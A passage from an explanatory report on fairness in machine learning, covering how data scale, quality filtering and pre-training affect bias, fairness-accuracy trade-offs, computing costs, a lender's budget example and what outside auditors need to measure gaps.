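| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training examples | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones were 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet on average, but 0.6 points less accurate on the worst group in CelebA and 4.2 points less accurate on UrbanCars. In these tests, using a bigger model did not remove the need for better data.

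The correlations make the case for a bigger dataset look clearer than it is, because they cover datasets that range from 13 million to 12.8 billion examples and also differ in source and filtering. The two LAION collections in Birhane's experiment allow a closer comparison. For smaller models with 16-pixel patches, going from 400 million pairs to 2 billion raised worst-group accuracy from 77% to 81% on CelebA and from 66% to 67% on UrbanCars. With 32-pixel patches, accuracy fell from 82% to 80% on CelebA but rose from 52% to 66% on UrbanCars.

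A model can also make fewer mistakes about a group while associating it with worse things. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) measured associations in 131 CLIP models. For example, it tested whether the numbers a model uses to represent pleasant words were closer to those for white faces than to those for Black faces. The strength of such associations depended on which dataset the developers had used, while neither the number of training examples nor the number of parameters had a significant effect.

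Size may still affect subtler judgments. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the impressions that models form from people's faces and found that larger datasets predicted a closer match between the structure of a model's biases and that of human biases. This is a natural result of learning from human captions, but it is the opposite of what someone collecting more data to remove bias would want.

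### Quality filters and the people they exclude

Most web data is unsuitable for training because much of it is spam, duplicated text or images with irrelevant captions. Developers can't check billions of examples by hand, so they use automatic filters, which need some definition of quality. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), by Gururangan and colleagues, argues that developers who select text also judge whose language is worth keeping.

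One common filtering method trains a small language model on text that developers consider good, then measures how well the model predicts each new document. As *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains, such a filter keeps text that resembles the model's training text. It can treat a well-written page in a minority dialect as an error. Languages with little text face a further risk because the software that identifies languages is less reliable for them.

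#### African American Language

The clearest measurements concern African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to search for it in 12 open collections of training text. They found it in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and in 0.03% of documents in FineWeb. In FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb that keeps only highly educational pages, the share was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of FineWeb's.

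They then tested 16 filters on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. But the classifier that sorted the texts makes many mistakes. Three native speakers checked documents that it had given a 50–60% probability of being in African American Language, and found features of the language in only 45% of them. Some of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter would be right to remove.

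Keeping every text would not give a model a good picture of how Black Americans speak either. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts with features of African American Language in C4, another collection, were probably not by a native speaker. Many seemed to be machine-made, and some were posts by companies imitating the language to sell things. The annotators also judged about a quarter of the texts to reinforce stereotypes, although they rarely agreed on which ones. C4's list of blocked words removed many such texts, but it also reduced the share of documents in African American Language from 0.11% to 0.07%.

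Most of the filters favored transcripts of natural conversation over song lyrics or social media posts. But few such transcripts are available online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filter. A developer who wants everyday speech would probably have to collect it with help from speakers of the language, since relaxing the filter would mostly add more of the kinds of text already common online.

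#### Filtered images

For images, Wang and colleagues tested filtering by comparing three datasets of 5 billion English image-caption pairs each. They used CLIP to select well-matched pairs for the first, trained another filter to select the second, and drew the third at random. Models trained on the CLIP selection did best on the Western tests, but both filtered datasets gave worse results than the random one on cultural diversity, and filtering could also worsen fairness. Because the datasets were the same size, the loss came from which pairs the filters kept.

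This may be because CLIP scores how well an image and caption match based on what it has learned. If it doesn't recognize a dish or a festival, it gives an accurate caption a low score, and the filter removes the pair from the next model's training data. A larger pool of raw data doesn't prevent this, because the same filter will reject the new examples too.

Filters can help with other problems. Sarridis and colleagues report that models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 79% on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the whole difference to curation. But the averages are over different model designs, and models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, another curated dataset of similar size, averaged only 50%.

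Whether a filter seems to reduce bias also depends on the test. DFN is a family of datasets selected by a neural network that scores image-text pairs. Models trained on the DFN-5B dataset had the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA, at 86%. But Ghate and colleagues found the strongest biased associations in models trained on the DFN family, and concluded that filtering for performance tends to increase bias.

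The study's evidence for a general effect is limited. Bias was similar across the other large dataset families, whether or not they were heavily filtered. The analysis also pooled tests about race, gender and age with tests of whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more strongly than insects. A model that is better at interpreting images and words will score as more biased on the insect test without treating anyone unfairly.

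*DataComp* (2023), a project that compares filtering methods, found that its models trained on filtered data classified 21% of Black men and 19% of East Asian men as women. The models almost never gave human faces a non-human label, the most notorious kind of error, so a check for that alone would have missed the gender errors.

### Does more text reduce bias in language models?

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, a stage called pre-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how stereotypes develop during this stage by testing copies of models saved at different points. The tests used pairs of sentences that differ in a stereotyped word, such as one describing Italians as lazy and another describing them as diligent. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped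 sentence more likely, so 50% means no overall preference.

In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, then stayed roughly level for the remaining 93%. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions followed a similar pattern, as did another family of models.

The stereotypes appeared at the same time as basic language ability. Models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly when its words appeared together more often in the training text, and this relationship also emerged early. A small fraction of the text was enough to reveal these patterns, whereas small samples hid such patterns in Zhioua and colleagues' very unequal data.

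A saved copy from early in training is not quite the same as a finished model trained on less text, because developers change the training settings during a run. Training separate models of the same size on different amounts of text would be a cleaner test. The results so far suggest that more text from the same source would neither remove stereotypes nor make them much stronger.

Changing the selection of training text had small and inconsistent effects on bias. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of the same size trained on different selections of data. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by one quality filter raised the bias score on one test by 3.7 points in one collection, but lowered it by 1.9 points in another. Some of this variation may be chance. Among ten smaller models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data, scores on that test had a standard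 deviation of 1.2 points. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the scores ranged over 19 points.

Removing a source could also help with one stereotype and not another. Leaving out Reddit text brought gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but race scores rose on one test and fell on the other.

After pre-training, developers train models further to follow instructions and give better answers. This further training changed the preferences only modestly in the three model families the researchers examined. Preferences for racial stereotypes became slightly weaker in all three, while preferences for profession stereotypes grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2. But these tests measure which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, and a model can rate a stereotyped sentence as more likely without repeating the stereotype to a user. The researchers also tried a question-answering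 test, but versions of the models saved early in training often failed to give a valid answer.

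## What do fairness, accuracy and computing cost trade against each other?

Narrowing a gap between groups can lower accuracy or require more data or computing time. Accuracy often falls by a few percentage points, but the loss can disappear when researchers measure accuracy against better labels. Some fairness corrections add almost nothing to training time, whereas using ten times as much training data makes each training run take about ten times as long.

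### When does a fairness constraint cost accuracy?

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, describe the trade-off between fairness and accuracy as a curve. For each level of accuracy, the curve gives the smallest fairness gap that any model of a given type can achieve. A developer whose model is on the curve can narrow the gap only by accepting more mistakes. If the model is off the curve, a different model of the same type can be both fairer and more accurate.

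If the lender's classifier already had the lowest achievable error rates, 10% in group A and 13% in group B, equalizing them would raise the overall error from 10.3% to 13%. But the lender's actual classifier, trained on 10,000 examples, is wrong about 12.1% of group A and 19.3% of group B. Replacing it with one that is wrong about 11% and 14% would narrow the gap from 7.2 points to 3 and cut overall error from 12.8% to 11.3%. Both would improve because the old classifier was poor, so the improvement would not show that fairness never reduces accuracy.

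The loss of accuracy also depends on the population. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, a lender who foresaw every outcome could satisfy demographic parity by approving half of each group. It would then refuse 10 good payers in every 100 applicants from A and approve 10 defaulters in every 100 from B, an error rate of 10%. If half of each group would repay, the same rule would cause no errors. For this reason, Taufiq and his co-authors oppose a single limit for every data set, such as a maximum gap of 10 points.

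Measured losses in accuracy are often small. In *FairGrad*, Maheshwari and Perrot (2022) present a method that checks each group's errors after every small batch of training examples, then gives more weight to the disadvantaged group and less to the advantaged one. Across ten data sets, accuracy usually fell by no more than 2 points, and by 4 at most, compared with ordinary training. The losses exceeded 2 points when they adapted an image-recognition network to photographs of faces. Accuracy at predicting gender fell from 86.9% to 84.0%, while the average difference between a racial group's selection rate and the overall rate fell from 4.5 points to 1.1. Accuracy at predicting age fell from 68.7% to 64.9%.

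Maheshwari and Perrot chose their models in a way that limited the loss of accuracy. For each method, they considered only models whose validation accuracy was within 3 points of that method's best, and picked the fairest of those. This is a reasonable way to choose a model for use, but we can learn little from it about how much accuracy would be lost by removing a gap completely.

### What if the test labels are biased?

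A fairness constraint can seem to reduce accuracy because the test labels count wrong decisions as correct, as the managers' biased records did in the hiring example.

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) added increasing amounts of label bias and selection bias to a data set, then compared six models on biased and unbiased test data. *How to be fair?* (2024), which revisits the experiment, reports that fairness and F1 score rose together on the unbiased test data. It also finds that reweighing corrected selection bias but not label bias, so a developer has to know which kind of bias the data have.

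These results come from artificial data. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference where the paper appeared, objected to the lack of real data sets (NeurIPS, 2019). The reviewer also questioned the new method that Wick and colleagues proposed, because it assumes that fair unlabeled examples are available.

*ABCFair* (2024) compares several fairness methods on a school performance data set that has both biased and unbiased labels. It trains the methods on the biased labels and tests them on both sets. Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the biased labels but more accurate when tested against the unbiased ones. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worst on the unbiased ones, so a company that chose its method by the usual test would have chosen badly. This is only one data set, and few others include a second, more reliable set of labels.

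A fair method can also be about as accurate as an unfair one when both are measured against better labels. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) simulates a decision maker who wants to select people with potential but only observes a proxy for it, such as university grades. A fair method scored lower than an unfair one on the proxy. The two scored about the same on potential itself, and the fair method discriminated much less.

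An accuracy loss can also be real. It is illusory only if the labels are wrong and the constraint pushes predictions toward the true outcomes. If two groups really do have different outcomes and the bank recorded them correctly, forcing equal approval rates produces mistakes.

### Equalizing by making predictions worse

A developer can also narrow a gap by treating the better-served group worse, which philosophers and lawyers call levelling down. Suppose a classifier classifies 95% of group A and 90% of group B correctly, and a fairness method changes those figures to 88% and 87%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 1, but both groups get less accurate predictions.

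Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained neural networks on the CelebA photographs with a penalty for unequal true positive rates between men and women. As they strengthened the penalty, the gap narrowed and overall accuracy fell, as the usual account of the trade-off predicts. But accuracy also fell for the worst-served group, which the penalty was supposed to help.

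The explanation depends on how flexible the model is. A simple model makes many mistakes on its own training data, so a constraint applied during training can shift some of those mistakes from one group to another. A large image network classifies nearly all its training images correctly in every group, so the constraint has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears on new images, where it comes mainly from differences in variance. Degrading the network's predictions can still reduce that gap, because a classifier that guesses at random satisfies equalized odds.

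Zietlow and colleagues treat noise as zero because most image data sets record one label per picture. This assumption is more accurate for clear photographs than for medical scans on which specialists disagree. Their advice to developers, which doesn't depend on the assumption, is to measure fairness on data kept out of training and to report accuracy for the worst-served group as well as the gap between groups. Of the methods they tested, only their own improved accuracy for the worst-served group. It creates varied synthetic images for whichever group is doing worst, to reduce variance where it is highest.

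Sometimes a model can meet an equality requirement only by levelling down. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of group A and 13% of group B, and the most accurate model with equal error rates is wrong about 15% of each. The unequal model is more accurate for both groups, so its total weighted error is lower whenever both groups have positive weights in training. Maheshwari and Perrot prove that in such cases their method can reach the equal model only by giving some group a negative weight, which rewards mistakes about its members. They suggest allowing a small gap instead of requiring exact equality.

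Another remedy is to rule out such models from the start. *What is Fair?* (2019), from Google Research, warns that equality constraints can reduce performance unevenly when the data are skewed. It proposes choosing only among Pareto-efficient models, those for which no group's performance can improve unless another's gets worse. This would exclude the equal model in the example.

### How does sample size affect the trade-off?

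With limited data, a developer can't expect to reach the best possible combination of fairness and accuracy. Khurana, Ravichandran and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms*, studied a method that estimates two probabilities from the training data and combines them into one score. For a lender that wants similar true positive rates, the score is

adjusted score = r × [1 − (λ/π)(g − c)]

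Here r is the applicant's probability of repaying, and g is the probability that a good payer with the same features belongs to group A. π is the overall repayment rate, λ is the weight given to fairness, and c is a cost parameter. The lender approves applicants whose adjusted score is above its threshold.

If π = 0.5, λ = 0.1, c = 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5, an applicant with a 52% chance of repaying and features typical of group A (g = 0.9) scores 0.478 and is refused a loan. An applicant with a 48% chance and features typical of group B (g = 0.1) scores 0.518 and gets one. Both applicants are close to the threshold, so an error of a few percentage points in either estimated probability could reverse the decision.

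A small sample makes such errors more common, and the resulting classifier falls short of the best balance between fairness and accuracy. Khurana and colleagues prove that enough training examples can make this shortfall as small as the developer likes. How quickly it shrinks depends on how hard the two probabilities are to learn and how many people are near the threshold. The shortfall is measured against the best classifier for the recorded outcomes, so reducing it does not correct for biased labels.

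The test set has to be large too. Taufiq and co-authors evaluated the same trained model on two samples of the COMPAS data and got two different trade-off curves. Between 62% and 66% accuracy, one curve had a larger gap than the other. A reader who didn't know that both curves came from the same model might have concluded that one training method was better.

They therefore calculate confidence intervals for the curve. One of their tools is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of error for accuracy that holds whatever the data look like:

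margin = √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

With 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error for accuracy of 3.0 percentage points on 2,000 test cases and 9.6 points on 200. The normal approximation gives a narrower margin, about 2.1 points for a classifier that is right about 65% of 2,000 people. The gap between two groups' error rates is less certain than overall accuracy because each group's rate is estimated from fewer people, so a test set of 2,000 can easily be too small to distinguish a 3-point gap from no gap. People in the test set can't also be in the training set, so a developer with few examples from a group has to choose between using them to train the classifier and using them to measure how well it treats that group.

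### Computing time and energy

FairGrad adds little to training time because ordinary training already calculates the predictions that FairGrad uses. Maheshwari and Perrot measured the average time for one pass through the training data.

| Model and data | Ordinary training | With FairGrad | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, Adult income | 0.277 seconds | 0.307 seconds | 11% |
| 20-layer network, Adult income | 0.672 seconds | 0.689 seconds | 3% |
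| ResNet18 image network, faces | 31.17 seconds | 31.59 seconds | 1% |
| BERT language model, tweets | 2,246 seconds | 2,294 seconds | 2% |

The increases on the Adult data are no larger than the normal variation between runs. The table covers a single pass, but developers also spend time searching for good settings. Maheshwari and Perrot trained a separate model, with 50 passes through the data, for every combination of settings they considered.

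Drawing a whole trade-off curve can take much more computing, since it usually means training hundreds of models with different penalties for unfairness. Taufiq and his co-authors trained only one, giving the network the strength of the penalty as an extra input and varying it at random during training. Afterward, the user can change that input to get a more accurate or a fairer version. This reduced computing by at least a factor of ten, and the curves agreed with those from separately trained models.

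Creating synthetic data also takes time. *FairMask* (Peng, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) compares Fair-SMOTE, which adds artificial rows, with a method that changes neither the classifier nor its training data. This method, also called FairMask, trains a small extra model to predict a protected attribute, such as sex, from a person's other features. When the classifier makes a decision, it receives the predicted sex instead of the real one. FairMask ran up to 600% faster than Fair-SMOTE. The next table shows how the methods performed on the Adult data with a random forest.

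| | Accuracy | High earners found | Gap between men and women in high earners found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83% | 53% | 24 points |
| Fair-SMOTE | 79% | 71% | 22 points |
| Reweighing | 75% | 71% | 7 points |
| FairMask | 83% | 56% | 6 points |

FairMask was faster, fairer and more accurate than Fair-SMOTE here, but it found fewer high earners. Its fairness advantage did not hold for race in the COMPAS data, where it reduced the corresponding gap from 10 points to 8, while Fair-SMOTE reduced it to 4. Fair-SMOTE's results also depend heavily on the classifier, since it had nearly closed the Adult gap with logistic regression.

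Few researchers report how much computing these methods require. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, reviewed 16 works on combining fairness between groups with similar treatment of similar individuals. Only one analyzed fairness, accuracy and computing requirements together. Its method took between 0.03 and 453 seconds. Another method took less than two minutes on one data set and over an hour on another, and a third took 30 to 45 minutes on the Adult data. These times come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The review also doesn't cover the many methods that deal only with gaps between groups.

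Training also uses energy, and using more of it doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In *Energy Usage Reports*, Lottick, Susai and colleagues (2019) trained four types of model on the Adult data and on criminal-justice records collected by the news organization ProPublica. Adding layers to a neural network increased its energy use but had an inconsistent effect on accuracy. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the labels of similar training examples, used about the same small amount of energy at every setting, although its accuracy changed substantially. The models were small, and the researchers did not measure gaps between groups. Their results support trying a model that uses little energy before one that uses more, but they can't show which is fairer.

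### How should a lender spend its budget?

In the lender example, buying more records in the old proportions gives

gap = 0.03 + 0.042/√k

where k is the size of the training set as a multiple of the original 10,000 examples. Per record, the first 90,000 extra examples narrow the gap about 32 times as much as the next 900,000.

The formula also shows that stricter targets quickly become impractical. A gap of 0.04 requires about 176,000 examples, 0.035 requires about 706,000, and 0.031 requires 17.6 million.

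Training time grows at least in proportion to the number of examples if the developer makes the same number of passes through the data. If one run on 10,000 examples takes an hour, a run on a million takes at least 100 hours. Repeating that larger run 50 times to choose settings takes at least 5,000 hours.

The table compares some alternatives at invented prices. An ordinary record costs $2, and a record from group B costs $10 because the lender has to look for these borrowers. Adding a feature costs $3 for each of the 10,000 people already in the data and is assumed to lower group B's error by 0.02 without changing group A's.

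| Option | Cost | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $0 | 0.121 | 0.193 | 0.072 |
| Make predictions worse for A | Almost nothing | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 1,000 records from B | $10,000 | 0.121 | 0.175 | 0.054 |
| New feature | $30,000 | 0.121 | 0.173 | 0.052 |
| 9,000 records from B | $90,000 | 0.121 | 0.150 | 0.029 |
| 90,000 records in the old proportions | $180,000 | 0.107 | 0.150 | 0.043 |
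| 990,000 records in the old proportions | $1,980,000 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.034 |

The 90,000 mixed records include 9,000 from group B, so B's error is the same as if the lender had bought only those 9,000. The other 81,000 records help group A, which widens the gap. A lender that cares only about the gap would save half the money by buying from B alone, but its customers in group A would miss out on a real improvement. The largest purchase is best for both groups, even though it leaves a wider gap than buying only the 9,000 targeted records.

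A new feature can also reduce the gap of 0.03 that would remain with unlimited records of the same kind. If it works as assumed, the gap could eventually fall to 0.01. But the lender also has to collect the feature from every future applicant, and it may help group A more, as measures of academic performance did in the law-school data. The lender should therefore try it on a sample first.

Relabeling isn't in the table because the learning curves are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct. At $20 per file, checking 200 of group B's recorded defaults would cost $4,000, and if a fifth of those loans were actually repaid, the check should find about 40 errors. This check makes sense before any of the larger purchases.

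### What does an outside auditor need?

Regulators and outside researchers face a similar choice when they measure a gap in someone else's model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether an auditor benefits more from seeing inside a model, querying it more or using more computing power.

They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data. The gap between two groups' average predictions varied widely across the classifiers. They then trained separate neural networks, the auditor's probes, to estimate a classifier's gap from its responses to between 4 and 100 queries. The probes had between 500 and 200,000 parameters. Some received only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, while others also received its raw scores or the activity of its internal layers.

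More queries reduced the average error of the estimated gap by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was moderately large. Enlarging the probe reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's scores and internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

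An auditor needs many queries to measure a gap in selection rates precisely. If both groups are selected about 50% of the time, the standard error of the gap is 10 percentage points with 50 people from each group and 1 point with 5,000.

Access matters much more if the company might cheat. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes reported the model's answer to a different query. Probes given only yes-or-no predictions detected this no better than chance, however many queries they used. On average, raw scores raised AUC by 0.08, and the internal layers nearest the output and the input added 0.06 and 0.05. An auditor with access only to predictions can therefore measure a gap fairly well if the company is honest, but may not notice if the company is cheating.

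The exact figures may not carry over to real audits. The classifiers used only five features, and the probes learned from more than a thousand other classifiers with known gaps, which a real auditor would rarely have. The experiment also measured differences in predictions, which does not require knowing the true outcomes. To compare false negative rates at a bank, an auditor would need to know which refused applicants would have repaid, and neither more queries nor access to the model's internal layers can provide that information.
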